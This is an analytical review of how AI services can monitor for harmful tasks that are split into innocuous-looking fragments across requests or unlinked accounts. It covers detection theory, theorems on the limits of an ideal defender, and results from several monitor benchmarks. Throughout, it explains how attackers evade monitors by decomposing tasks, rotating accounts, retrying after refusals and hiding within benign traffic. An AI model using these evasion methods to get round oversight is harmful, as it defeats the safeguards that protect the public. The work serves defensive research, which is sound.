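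But people's questions depend on their work. If one benign user in 1,000 is a registrar who is arranging a loan and asks all three questions, the false-alarm rate rises to about 0.1%. With 100 thieves in a million users, about one flag in twelve would be correct. The three questions together are still far better evidence than any one of them alone.

A longer record includes everything in the shorter one, so the best possible monitor never does worse with more requests, as Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on detecting AI-written text. But it may not do any better, because if thieves and registrars send the same sequences equally often, even the best monitor can't tell them apart, however long the record is.

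### Small differences that add up

Suppose users choose each request independently, so that combinations of requests give no extra evidence. Small differences in frequency can still add up. In the earlier example with three types of request, malicious users send types A, B and C with frequencies 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and benign users with frequencies 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The likelihood ratio for a sequence is the product of the ratios for its requests, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Each type-A request adds 0.118 to this sum, each type-B request adds nothing, and each type-C request subtracts 0.223.

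The *relative entropy* D is the average amount that a malicious user's request adds:

D = Σ m(x) · ln(m(x)/b(x)).

In this example, D = 0.45 × ln 1.125 + 0.35 × ln 1 + 0.20 × ln 0.8, or about 0.0084. A benign user's total instead falls by an average of about 0.0087 per request. Random variation hides both trends at first, because the standard deviation of a single step is about fifteen times the average gain.

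*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) developed tests that check the evidence after every observation and stop as soon as it is strong enough. A service could use a one-sided version to flag an account when its likelihood ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the share of benign accounts the service is willing to flag. If α is 1%, the ratio must reach 100.

This rule's limit on false alarms holds however long the service watches. Each sequence that ends when the ratio first reaches 100 is at least 100 times as probable from a malicious user as from a benign one. The probabilities of all such sequences add up to at most 1 for a malicious user, so they add up to at most 1% for a benign user.

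The logarithm of the ratio has to climb to ln(1/α), and a malicious user's requests raise it by D on average. The test therefore needs about

ln(1/α) / D

requests. With an α of 1% and a D of 0.0084, that is about 550 linked requests.

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that no test can beat this average if it eventually catches every malicious user and flags at most a share α of benign ones. This follows from another form of the data processing inequality, by which processing data cannot increase relative entropy. A decision that flags all malicious users and a share α of benign users has a relative entropy of ln(1/α). The requests must contribute at least that much, and each contributes only D, so catching a malicious user takes at least ln(1/α)/D requests on average.

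Tightening the limit on false alarms, α, from 1% to about 1 in 10,000 only doubles the number of requests needed, to about 1,100. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, a service needs this stricter limit for half its flags to be right.

A service can also save time by clearing some accounts early and accepting that it will miss some malicious users. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* gives Wald's approximation for this case. Under that approximation, missing 10% of malicious users reduces the average from 550 requests to about 456, and missing half of them reduces it to about 193.

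If D is 0 for whole sequences, malicious and benign users are equally likely to send any given sequence. The likelihood ratio then stays at 1, so no number of requests is enough to tell the two groups apart. However, D can be 0 for each single request and still be positive for the whole sequence. In the example with two buildings, each question has a D of 0, but each pair has a D of ln 2, or about 0.69.

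### Short tasks

The museum theft needs only three answers, not 550. If thieves differ from benign users only in how often they send each of the three types of request, linking three requests raises TV from 0.05 to about 0.09. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1.125³, or 1.42, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate detects at most 1.42% of thieves. With ten requests, it detects at most 3.2%. Even an account that sent only type A requests would need to send 40 to reach a ratio of 100.

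Some differences of the same size can be detected after far fewer requests. TV is also 0.05 in the earlier example, where 5% of malicious requests and no benign ones ask how long the delivery door stays unlocked. A malicious user asks that question once in 20 requests on average, and the service can flag it immediately. If one benign request in 2,000 also asks about the door, D is about 0.18 and Wald's test needs about 25 requests.

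So when a task is short, a service can detect the thief only from an unusual question or an unusual combination of questions. The thief will have finished long before slight differences in how often people ask common questions provide enough evidence.

### Benign users who differ from one another

The calculation so far treats benign users as one group with known habits. A service that promises a 1% false-alarm rate to every kind of user has to test against the kind that most resembles the thieves. The bound that Agrawal and colleagues prove then uses the smallest relative entropy between the malicious distribution and any benign one.

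Suppose caterers send the three types of request with frequencies 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21, which are closer to the thieves' frequencies than the average user's are. D falls to about 0.00035, and the service needs about 13,000 linked requests to tell a thief from a caterer. If registrars send the three types with exactly the same frequencies as the thieves, D is 0.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, derives a related limit for universities that check essays for AI use. Suppose a share π of honest students have writing within a total variation (TV) distance of δ from AI text. A detector that catches a share β of AI essays must wrongly flag at least π × (β − δ) of all honest students. If π is 10%, δ is 0.05 and β is 80%, it wrongly flags at least 7.5% of them. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured π or δ directly.

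The same inequality applies to linked requests if x stands for the whole sequence. A monitor may distinguish thieves from the average visitor very well and still flag most of the registrars.

### The square-root law

Halving a small difference roughly quadruples the number of requests needed to detect it. If only a tenth of an account's requests follow the malicious mix in the three-type example and the rest follow the benign mix, TV falls from 0.05 to 0.005, and Wald's test needs about 57,000 requests instead of 550.

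The number of *extra* suspicious requests an account can hide therefore grows only with the square root of its traffic. The same pattern appears in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking files such as photographs. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker (2007) studied the case where someone spreads a message across many files and an inspector combines the evidence from all of them. The amount that could be safely hidden grew only with the square root of the number of files, so four times as many files could hide only twice as much.

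Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved a version for radio in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. In their model, Alice sends Bob a faint signal while Willie, a warden, listens for anything beyond the usual noise. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the TV for n independent observations is at most √(nD/2).

For a weak signal, D is proportional to the square of the signal's power. To keep TV below a fixed limit as n grows, Alice must reduce her power in proportion to 1/√n. Each observation carries information roughly in proportion to the power, so n observations carry about √n bits. If Alice tries to make this total grow faster than √n, either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can no longer read the message reliably. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) traces the resemblance between the radio and steganography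 laws to the mathematics of hypothesis testing.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* applies the law to requests. Let p be the share of ordinary requests that fall in an area useful to the attacker. If the attacker raises this share slightly to c, the relative entropy per request is about (c − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). Keeping the total over n requests below ln(1/α) limits the number of extra useful requests to about

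√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α)).

The paper reports a measured p of 1.48% in public chat records. At 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks, n is 19,680, and with an α of 1% the formula gives about 51 extra useful requests. The same number of requests from ordinary users would include about 291 useful ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 17. The hidden excess is therefore about three standard deviations, roughly what could pass for unusual chance variation. With a hundred times the traffic, the excess could grow only tenfold, to about 514.

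The estimate assumes an ideal monitor that knows p exactly and which accounts to watch. It also assumes the attacker's useful requests look exactly like other people's requests in the same area. A weaker monitor would miss more than 51 extra requests, and a less careful attacker could hide fewer.

However, the law limits only useful requests beyond the number ordinary users send, so the first 291 attract no suspicion. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* explains that when hidden content matches ordinary traffic perfectly, the amount that can be hidden safely grows in direct proportion to the traffic. According to the paper, a perfect match is unlikely for complex material such as digital media, because neither the person hiding a message nor the inspector knows exactly what ordinary files look like.

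Matching is easier with harmless requests than with photographs. Someone who hides a message in a photograph has to change the photograph, but a thief can ask for the closing time exactly as a visitor would. Matching a whole sequence is harder, because the thief doesn't know how often visitors who ask about closing times go on to ask about glass. The law therefore seriously hinders someone who needs thousands of answers on a rare subject, but hardly affects someone who needs three common facts.

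### The dispute over AI-written text

Researchers had a similar argument in 2023 about whether a detector can tell AI-written text from human writing. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that no detector's AUROC, its chance of scoring a random AI text above a random human one, can exceed

1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.1, the limit is about 0.6, not much better than guessing. To catch 90% of AI text with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

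They argued that the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated texts would shrink as language models learned to imitate people more closely. To test this, they sorted the tokens of both kinds of text into five groups and compared short sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. But by the data processing inequality, the TV between the full texts may be much larger than this estimate.

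Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that this pessimism comes from judging one text at a time. A social media account, for example, may have hundreds of posts. If the posts are independent and all come from one source, the TV between a collection of human posts and a collection of AI posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows, unless human and AI text have exactly the same distribution.

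Their theorem puts the number of texts needed for an AUROC of ε on the order of (1/δ²) · ln(1/(1 − ε)), where δ is the TV per text. This is better understood as a number that is enough even in hard cases than as a requirement, which is how they present it. For example, the question about the delivery door has a δ of 0.05, so 1/δ² is 400, yet it reveals a malicious user after about 20 requests on average.

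In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. A second text would not normally add so much, so part of the gain may have come from rebuilding the training data in pairs. Several other detectors also improved with longer texts, as the theory predicts.

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers, because one is about what happens as the distributions move closer together and the other is about how much evidence can accumulate from the remaining difference. The setting determines which result matters more. Garland points out that a university often has only one essay from a student whose usual style it doesn't know, and suggests building a profile from several pieces of the student's work.

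Only the reply's mathematics of accumulating evidence also applies to split tasks. If malicious accounts persistently differ from benign ones, even slightly, a service that collects enough linked requests can detect the malicious ones.

The optimism about finding such a difference applies less well to a sequence of requests. A language model writes every post on an automated account, so every post can add evidence, and the account has to keep posting to be useful. But a thief may send only three relevant requests among hundreds of sincere questions about recipes or homework, and can stop once the third is answered.

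Evidence can also accumulate across requests only if they can be linked to the same person. Posts on a social media account are already grouped under one name, but a thief who sends one request from each of three unlinked accounts leaves three sequences of one request each.

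## What if the requests come from accounts that cannot be linked?

When a thief asks each question from a separate account, the service loses the evidence it would get from linking the questions. Sun and colleagues worked out how much protection the best possible monitor could still give, and how much it would burden people who ask the same questions for ordinary reasons. The answer depends mainly on whether ordinary users reuse their accounts and whether people can try again after a refusal.

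### Accounts and the people behind them

A service can't directly see who is sending requests, so it uses accounts, payment details, network addresses and timing to sort requests into groups that each seem to come from one user. Sun and colleagues distinguish such a group from an *access coalition*, which is whoever can combine a set of answers. A thief who uses three accounts is one coalition, but the thief's requests fall into three groups. Five strangers who share an account are separate coalitions, even though the service groups their requests together.

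In practice, one actor can use many accounts, and one account can carry requests from several actors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training data. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. Anthropic's later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nearly 5,000 accounts that served Alibaba. After Anthropic banned them, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from two other companies.

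Accounts can also combine requests from strangers on a large scale. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports on servers that let many customers reach American models through shared accounts. The provider sees the relay server but not the people using it.

Anthropic nevertheless traced the three earlier campaigns to particular companies through network addresses, request metadata and other technical clues. In one campaign, the accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. But those campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. A thief who asked only three questions would leave much less evidence, and Anthropic can only report the campaigns it noticed. Brown and colleagues, whose defence assumes stable accounts, add that opening and rotating accounts may create anomalies that a platform can detect.

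This problem is older than chatbots. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority, one party can pose as many different parties under any realistic conditions. A chatbot company could act as that authority by checking identities, although this has drawbacks. Sun and colleagues consider the accounts that remain unlinked after the service has used all its evidence.

### A monitor with almost all the information

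The *ideal defender* has every request anyone has sent so far, the exact grouping of requests by account, and unlimited computing power. It can also know exactly what each answer would provide, so it never misunderstands a question. It must allow or block each request before answering, without knowing future requests.

The ideal defender lacks only information about who will combine the answers, so it doesn't know which requests belong to an attack.

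A weaker monitor cannot outperform the ideal defender, because the ideal defender could ignore its extra information and make the same decisions. Any limit on the ideal defender therefore also applies to every monitor that works from the same records, including one that reads a model's activations.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose one account asks when the museum closes, a second asks about display-case glass and a third asks for the delivery entrance. All three accounts could belong to a single thief, or they could belong to a visitor, a conservator and a caterer who have never met. The words, account labels and times would be the same in either case.

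Any monitor therefore makes the same decisions in both worlds if its random draws are the same. This follows from the same request-by-request argument used for signals computed from a service's records. If the monitor allows all three requests, the thief has a plan in the first world and nobody has one in the second. The service cannot tell from its records which world it was in, even afterwards. Blocking everyone prevents the theft but doesn't reveal whether there was a thief.

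To be safe in every possible case, a service would have to refuse at least one request in every set that could complete the plan. If ten people ask each of three questions, there are 1,000 ways to pick one person per question, and any of these sets might belong to a thief. Refusing nine of the ten people who ask about the entrance is not enough, because the tenth may be the thief. The service would refuse the fewest people by choosing one question and refusing all ten who ask it.

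The argument shows that both worlds are possible, but not that they are equally common. If nearly every such set of requests came from a thief, refusing them would hurt few innocent people. Measuring that harm requires an assumption about how common each world is, and the first theorem supplies one.

### The cost of blocking without knowing whom

The theorem assumes that each fragment arrives in a group with matched benign requests. Given everything the service can observe, each request in the group is equally likely to be the thief's. Sun and colleagues call this *role exchangeability*, and it means the total variation distance between fragments and their matches is 0. The theorem also assumes that the thief gets only one attempt at each fragment.

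Let B be the number of matched benign requests that the monitor blocks on average. To find D, take each harmful task's least-requested fragment, count its matched benign requests, and add up these counts over all tasks. Theorem 1 states that

attack success ≥ 1 − B/D,

where attack success is the success rate of the task that the monitor protects least well. The limit reaches zero when B equals D.

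Suppose the museum service receives nine matched benign requests for each fragment. There is one task, so D is 9. The three questions therefore have 27 matched benign requests in total. If the service may block 1% of them, B is 0.27 and the thief succeeds at least 97% of the time. If it may block three of the 27, the thief succeeds two times in three. To stop every thief, the service must block nine benign requests, a third of the total.

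The thief is equally likely to be any of the ten people who ask a question, so for every time the monitor blocks the thief's request for a given fragment, it blocks nine matched benign requests on average. To stop the plan with probability r, the monitor must block at least one of the thief's three fragment requests with probability r, which means blocking at least 9 × r benign requests on average. The thief's success rate is 1 − r, which gives the formula.

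The ideal defender can reach this limit by tossing a weighted coin that comes up heads with probability B/D. It refuses everyone who asks the least-requested question if the coin lands heads, and nobody if it lands tails. This method stops slightly more thieves than blocking requests at random. A monitor that independently blocks each request for any of the three questions with 10% probability refuses 2.7 benign requests on average and stops 27.1% of thieves. The coin-toss method stops 30% while refusing the same average number of benign requests.

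With several tasks, the defender should use one coin flip for all of them. Suppose two museums face the same situation and the service can protect each only half the time. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is 75% with separate flips and 50% with a shared flip.

Refusing any one fragment stops the whole plan, so the number of ordinary people the service must refuse depends on the fragment that fewest of them request. If only two conservators ask about glass, D falls to 2, and the service should refuse that question and answer the other two. If nobody else asks for one of the fragments, the service can stop the plan by refusing that fragment, without refusing any matched users.

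A similar bound holds when the match is slightly imperfect. Suppose the monitor is at most L times as likely to block the thief's request as a matched benign one. The same proof then shows that the attack's success rate is at least 1 − L × B/D. With L = 1.125, as in the three-type example, and the 1% limit on blocking, the thief's minimum success rate falls only from 97% to 96.6%.

### Why returning users help

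The nine requests about the entrance might all come from one catering company using the same account, which the service can recognise. A rule that refuses the first request from any unfamiliar account and allows requests from familiar ones would stop the theft by blocking the thief's new account, and it would refuse one benign request instead of nine.

Sun and colleagues calculated both extremes for the same 91 programming tasks and 11,393 matched benign requests. When every benign user has a new account, D is 1,998, so stopping every attack means making mistakes on 17.54% of the matched requests. When the matched requests for each fragment come from one stable, recognisable group, the rule makes one mistake per task, for a total of 91, or 0.80% of the matched requests.

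To test intermediate cases, the researchers generated 800 random ways of sorting the benign requests into accounts. With a limit of 1% on matched requests blocked, attack success ranged from 36% at the 5th percentile to 91% at the 95th, with a median of 80%. How much it helps to watch for new accounts therefore depends heavily on how real users behave, which Sun and colleagues had no data on. Legitimate customers also start out new, and some, such as a caterer who needs the museum's entrance for only one event, never become familiar.

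Harmful tasks that share a fragment are easier to stop, because refusing that fragment disrupts all of them. When every account is new, the cost of stopping them falls from 17.54% to 13.41% if the tasks share 80% of their fragments.

### Retries

People who receive a refusal often try again. Theorem 2 allows R attempts at each fragment, for benign users as well as the attacker. Let d be the share of matched benign users whom the monitor would have to refuse to stop every attack, and β the share of their requests, including repeated ones, that it may block. Then

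attack success ≥ 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1) × β)).

With one attempt, this becomes 1 − β/d, which is the first theorem written in shares instead of counts. With more attempts, the limit rises because the monitor must refuse the thief every time. It cannot tell the thief from the caterers, so it must also refuse the caterers' repeated requests, and each refused caterer uses up R blocks of the monitor's allowance instead of one.

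In the median random grouping, d is 0.0506, so the monitor would have to refuse 506 of 10,000 matched benign users to stop every attack. With a β of 1% and one attempt per user, it can refuse 100 of them, which stops about 20% of attacks. With sixteen attempts per user, it can refuse only about six, because refusing six users blocks about 100 requests. Attack success then rises from about 80% to 98.75%.

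The same formula also describes the rule that refuses unfamiliar accounts. With β at 1%, it gives these success rates:

| How benign users appear | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stable group per fragment (d = 0.0080) | 0% | 37.1% | 68.5% | 92.1% |
| Median random grouping (d = 0.0506) | 80.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| Every account new (d = 0.1754) | 94.3% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.6% |

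This increase depends on counting blocked *requests*. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts a benign user as denied only if every attempt fails. If f is the share of users denied, the limit is 1 − f/d, however many attempts people get. With f at 1%, attack success in the median case is 80% whether people get one attempt or sixteen. A caterer who gives up after one refusal gets no more help than one who gives up after sixteen, so counting users seems at least as reasonable as counting requests. If users are counted, retries do not weaken a monitor that refuses consistently.

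Accounts that cannot be linked weaken an inconsistent monitor. Suppose every attempt at a fragment independently has a 50% chance of getting through. A thief who needs three fragments succeeds 12.5% of the time with one attempt at each, 91% with five and 99.7% with ten. Caterers who persist also get their answers, so the monitor ends up blocking few people of either kind. To stop persistent thieves, it must always withhold at least one of the fragments, and under the theorem's assumption it must then withhold that fragment from the matched benign users too.

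### What each side learns from a refusal

When a service refuses a request, the attacker learns that it did not get through, but the service learns nothing from its own decision. After refusing ten people who asked about the delivery entrance, it still cannot tell which of them was a thief, or whether any was.

The service would need outside evidence to find out, but the attacker would not, because the attacker wants an answer and can see at once whether the service gave one.

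Sun and colleagues tested how much this difference matters in 3,072 simulated settings. An attacker who committed in advance to one approach had a median success rate of 47.2%. An attacker who learned only from which requests got through reached 99.4%, close to the 99.8% of one who knew every probability from the start. The monitors stayed fixed while the attacker learned, so the simulation does not cover a service that keeps changing its rules, which might be harder to learn from.

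### How the experiment worked

The experiment used the 91 tasks for which every fragment had at least ten matched benign requests. These tasks required a total of 365 *operations* (separate pieces of program functionality), and each fragment asked for one operation. The researchers used some families of tasks to train the monitors, some to set the monitors' thresholds, and 20 for the main evaluation. They also prepared 11 families that did not appear in any monitor's training data.

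To hide the attacker's requests among the benign ones, they kept the traffic fixed and changed only which request counted as the attacker's. In the museum example, this would mean keeping the same ten questions about the entrance but calling a different person the thief each time. Over 64 rounds, each request for an operation counted as the attacker's about equally often.

The test included ten policies. One blocked nothing, two evaluated each request separately, and six kept some memory of earlier requests. The tenth was a version of the ideal defender that had exact information about which operation each request would provide. Several of the others were adapted from published monitors, including the one in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), which outperformed a standard monitor in that paper's test but did not solve the problem.

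### Recognising a request without recognising its sender

Most of the monitors were good at recognising what a request would provide. Five of the eight scoring methods scored a request for one of the 365 operations higher than an unrelated request 97% to 99% of the time. Recognising when a set of requests completed a task was harder. A larger model did this with an AUROC of 0.758, and catching every complete set meant wrongly flagging 48.3% of the incomplete ones.

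The program that generated the matched benign requests began every one with the same 162 characters, and no original fragment began that way. Several monitors at first also seemed able to tell the original fragments from these matches. A method that only counted words and characters reached an AUROC of 0.9999 because it had learned to recognise that opening.

After the researchers removed the added material, all eight methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. The methods could still identify what the requests would provide.

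### Attack success within the limits

A policy passed only if it blocked at most 1% of matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table gives results for the main evaluation with one attempt per fragment. For reference, the last row shows a monitor outside the ten policies that is given the identity of whoever will combine the answers.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
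|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Word and character patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Judge with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known operations | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of what answers provide | 0% | 22.34% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

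Within both limits, the running summary stopped fewer than 3% of attacks, and the other four monitors stopped none.

One of the four was the system from *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own test, on traffic without account labels, it had caught more than 76% of split tasks while flagging under 0.2% of benign requests, but those benign requests were not matched to the fragments. The version adapted for the new test read less than 5% of each long request. The researchers fixed this, but the system still had no useful setting within the limits.

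On the 11 unfamiliar families, the running-summary monitor cut attack success to 2.5%, but only by blocking 64.7% of matched benign requests. Even with the best threshold chosen after the results were known, the lowest attack success that any monitor achieved was 96.3% with 1% of matched benign requests blocked and 60.3% with 10% blocked.

Attacks succeeded more often when there were more matched benign requests for each fragment. With about 11.6 per fragment, attacks succeeded at least 99.4% of the time against every policy within the limits, and always succeeded when the attacker had a second attempt. With only one per fragment, the running-summary monitor held attack success to 39.8% on the first attempt and 84.2% after five.

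### Perfect knowledge of the answers

The policy with exact knowledge had information that the others lacked. It kept one record of every operation that anyone had obtained and blocked any request that would complete a task. This stopped every attack but also blocked 22.34% of the 2,167 matched benign requests in that part of the experiment. For example, once one person has asked about closing hours and another about glass, the policy would refuse every caterer who asks about the entrance.

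When the same policy kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no matched requests, and an attacker who used new accounts always succeeded. Both versions had perfect information about every request. A monitor that also had information about who combined the answers could stop every attack without denying anyone.

Part of the 22.34% comes from having to decide before later requests arrive. A policy that knew the whole sequence in advance could have stopped every attack by blocking about 17.1% of the matched requests, roughly a quarter less. The remaining 17.1% comes from not knowing who is pooling.

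Whether a loss of 22% is too high depends on how many people it affects. In one of the simulated traffic mixes, only 0.061% of benign requests matched a fragment. Stopping every attack would mean blocking about a quarter of these, or 0.0155% of all benign requests. Sun and colleagues object that adding unrelated traffic makes any policy look less harmful without helping the people it blocks, which is a good reason to report the two rates separately. But a company might still accept the loss if the attacks could do severe enough harm, just as it might refuse a dangerous request from everyone.

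### What the experiment cannot establish

The theorems' main condition is exchangeability, which the experiment satisfies by design. Each request for an operation was used as the attacker's equally often, so no monitor could have learned from the text which one was the attacker's. This design tests what follows from exchangeability. The results are therefore not evidence that thieves and caterers are indistinguishable in real traffic.

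The result of comparing original fragments with benign matches was less certain in advance, because the two groups had different origins. However, language models wrote the matches starting from the fragments, so the near-chance scores show only that such rewritten requests are hard to tell from the originals once the shared opening is removed.

The working monitors were also weaker than a company's could be. The four that used language models as judges relied on a small model with about two billion parameters and gave it only the first 400 characters of each request. For nearly all the matched benign requests, those characters contained only background text, not the question. Better monitors would probably recognise requests and completed tasks more accurately, but they could not beat the limits in the theorems while exchangeability holds, because those limits apply even with perfect recognition.

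All the tasks were synthetic programming problems, so automatic tests could confirm a match. A match is harder to check for advice about chemistry or museum security, where two similar answers may differ in one important detail. The researchers also invented the ways of sorting benign users into accounts, so the range from 0.80% to 17.54% describes possible traffic rather than any particular service.

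How much the theorems matter in practice therefore depends on how often ordinary users request the rarest fragment of a harmful task, and on whether they do so from accounts the service recognises. If ordinary users rarely request it, D is close to zero, and the service can stop the task by refusing that fragment, even if it cannot link any accounts.

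## How closely do real fragments resemble ordinary use?

The theorems set severe limits only where ordinary users send requests like the fragments about as often as attackers do. Measuring these rates directly would require a service's full traffic and a reliable list of the attackers in it. Researchers outside the companies have neither, so they write fragments, mix them with other requests and test whether a monitor can pick them out. The results depend heavily on which benign requests they use for comparison.

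### Harmless requests and ordinary requests

*Hidden in Plain Sight* tested whether fragments look harmless to someone who doesn't know what they are for. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks for AI agents in a simulated office with databases, file storage and messaging. Nearly half the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. A language model split each task into three to nine fragments, six on average. The researchers then gave each fragment on its own to three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guards labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the fragments benign. In a sample of 150 fragments, the guards' labels matched human labels 95% to 99% of the time.

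A low flag rate per fragment adds up over a whole task. If a guard flags 3% of fragments and its flags are independent, it will flag at least one fragment in about 17% of six-fragment tasks (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17). A service with such a guard would stop some attacks, but DecompBench can't show how many ordinary users it would block, because the benchmark contains none of their requests.

The theorems' main assumption is that the fragments are common among ordinary users, and the guards' labels don't test it. A guard labels a request benign if it breaks none of the guard's rules, even if hardly anyone ever sends it. The question about how long the museum's delivery door stays unlocked is one example.

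The agents in DecompBench also worked on the same files and databases throughout, though they kept no memory from one fragment to the next. The guards never received those files or databases. A company that recorded which requests touched the same files could link them, even across separate conversations. This wouldn't help against the museum thief, who combines the answers at home.

### Fragments from one account

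Brown and colleagues compared fragments with other kinds of prompts by running them through Llama-3-8B and plotting the model's activations on a two-dimensional map, where prompts with similar activations lie close together. Jailbreak prompts landed near questions that leading models refuse. Fragments of those refused questions landed mostly near questions that models answer, and splitting a question into more pieces moved its fragments closer to the answered questions.

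The map suggests that the fragments resemble ordinary use but can't establish it, because it compresses thousands of numbers into two. By the data processing inequality, this compression can hide a difference between groups but can't create one. The retrained text filter's score of 0.76 showed that some difference remained in the text.

Brown and colleagues then gave the monitor each user's history, which ranged from 10 to 400 requests. The monitor passed up to 30 of the most suspicious requests to a language model, which judged the user as a whole. This raised the retrained filter's score only from 0.76 to 0.79. With a larger model, Llama-3-70B, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86, perhaps because that model was better at connecting the requests. False alarms still rose considerably with every classifier they tried when most of a malicious user's history was harmless. The benign users in the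 test had also sent only pieces of harmless questions, so none of them resembled the registrar, who asks for everything the thief needs.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared whole sequences of requests, drawn from 582 harmful tasks and 583 benign ones that had already been split into smaller requests. A language model played both the agent that carried out the requests and the tools it used. A monitor that rated only the agent's latest message scored a harmful sequence above a benign one 90% of the time, compared with 96% for a monitor that read the whole conversation. With false alarms held to 10%, the first monitor detected 78% of harmful sequences and the second detected 96%.

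These sequences were therefore clearly distinguishable. But the benign users in the test had different tasks from the malicious ones, so a monitor could succeed by noticing a harmful subject as it emerged. A 10% false-alarm rate is also too high for most services. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

The timing of the flags raises another doubt. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each harmful sequence from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the goal. The best monitor raised its first flag within that stretch in only about half of the sequences. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. An early flag still stops the attack, but malicious and ordinary users are most likely to behave alike during preparatory steps, so in real traffic many early flags would probably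 fall on ordinary users. The researchers also caution that their synthetic data does not test a monitor against someone trying to evade it.

### Fragments from many accounts

The later paper *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* shares four authors with the user-history experiment and studies attacks spread across accounts. Its monitor groups requests by similarity instead of by sender.

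A small language model first scores each new request for suspicion. The system then embeds the request with its context and places it in the cluster of earlier requests it most resembles, whichever accounts they came from. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries. If the new request is suspicious enough, or if several moderately suspicious ones have built up in its cluster, a language model reads the cluster's entries together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

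To test it, the researchers used hacking exercises like those in security competitions and adopted a policy that treated them as forbidden. One model divided each exercise among agents on separate accounts. At a modest false-alarm rate, an ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks by agents. The researchers then hid the attack conversations among 10 or 100 times as many benign ones, mostly about coding or browsing the web.

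| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With a more sensitive setting and 100 times as much benign traffic, the clustering monitor caught 85.0% of attacks while refusing 4.30% of benign conversations. The ordinary monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. The clustering monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In the slowest cases, attackers took about 25 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37 under the ordinary monitor.

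The paper reports that this advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. In the table, both monitors catch fewer attacks at the higher level of traffic, but the false-alarm rates also differ between the two levels, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of traffic. False alarms were a problem even there, since a rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 of the 27,200 benign conversations that came with one set of 272 attack conversations. A real service would probably have far more than 100 benign conversations for each malicious one.

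According to the paper, the method works because fragments of one attack share subtle features "inherited from the exploit objective". Pieces of a break-in are likely to concern the same program and call for related techniques, while most coding conversations involve neither. Students and security professionals practising on the same exercises would make the requests that most closely match the fragments. Since the test's policy counted those exercises as forbidden, the results don't show whether the monitor could tell them from attackers.

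Six people with full access to the monitor's workings then spent two months attacking it, making more than 100,000 attempts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. To the researchers' surprise, this also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers kept reusing variants of the same prompt under new user names. Failed attempts therefore provide evidence, but a thief whose three questions are all answered the first time leaves no failed attempts to detect. The researchers acknowledge that someone can still disguise a task with enough effort.

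*TwinGate* describes a monitor for traffic with no account labels. Its designers trained a small language model to give similar embeddings to fragments of the same harmful task, even when the fragments had little in common on the surface, and to keep benign requests away from them. When a new request arrives, a model without this training first checks whether someone has already sent nearly the same one. If so, the system repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, the system blocks the request if its embedding from the trained model is close enough to that of any earlier request.

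The data included 8,681 harmful tasks and 250,625 benign ones, all split by the same three language models, so TwinGate could not succeed just by recognising a splitter's style. In its designers' own test, it caught more than 76% of the harmful tasks. The first block came on average between the second and third fragments, after the attacker had received one or two answers. TwinGate flagged under 0.2% of benign requests, while a rival monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests flagged more than 10%. TwinGate did only slightly worse on fragments from a splitter that its designers had left out of the training data.

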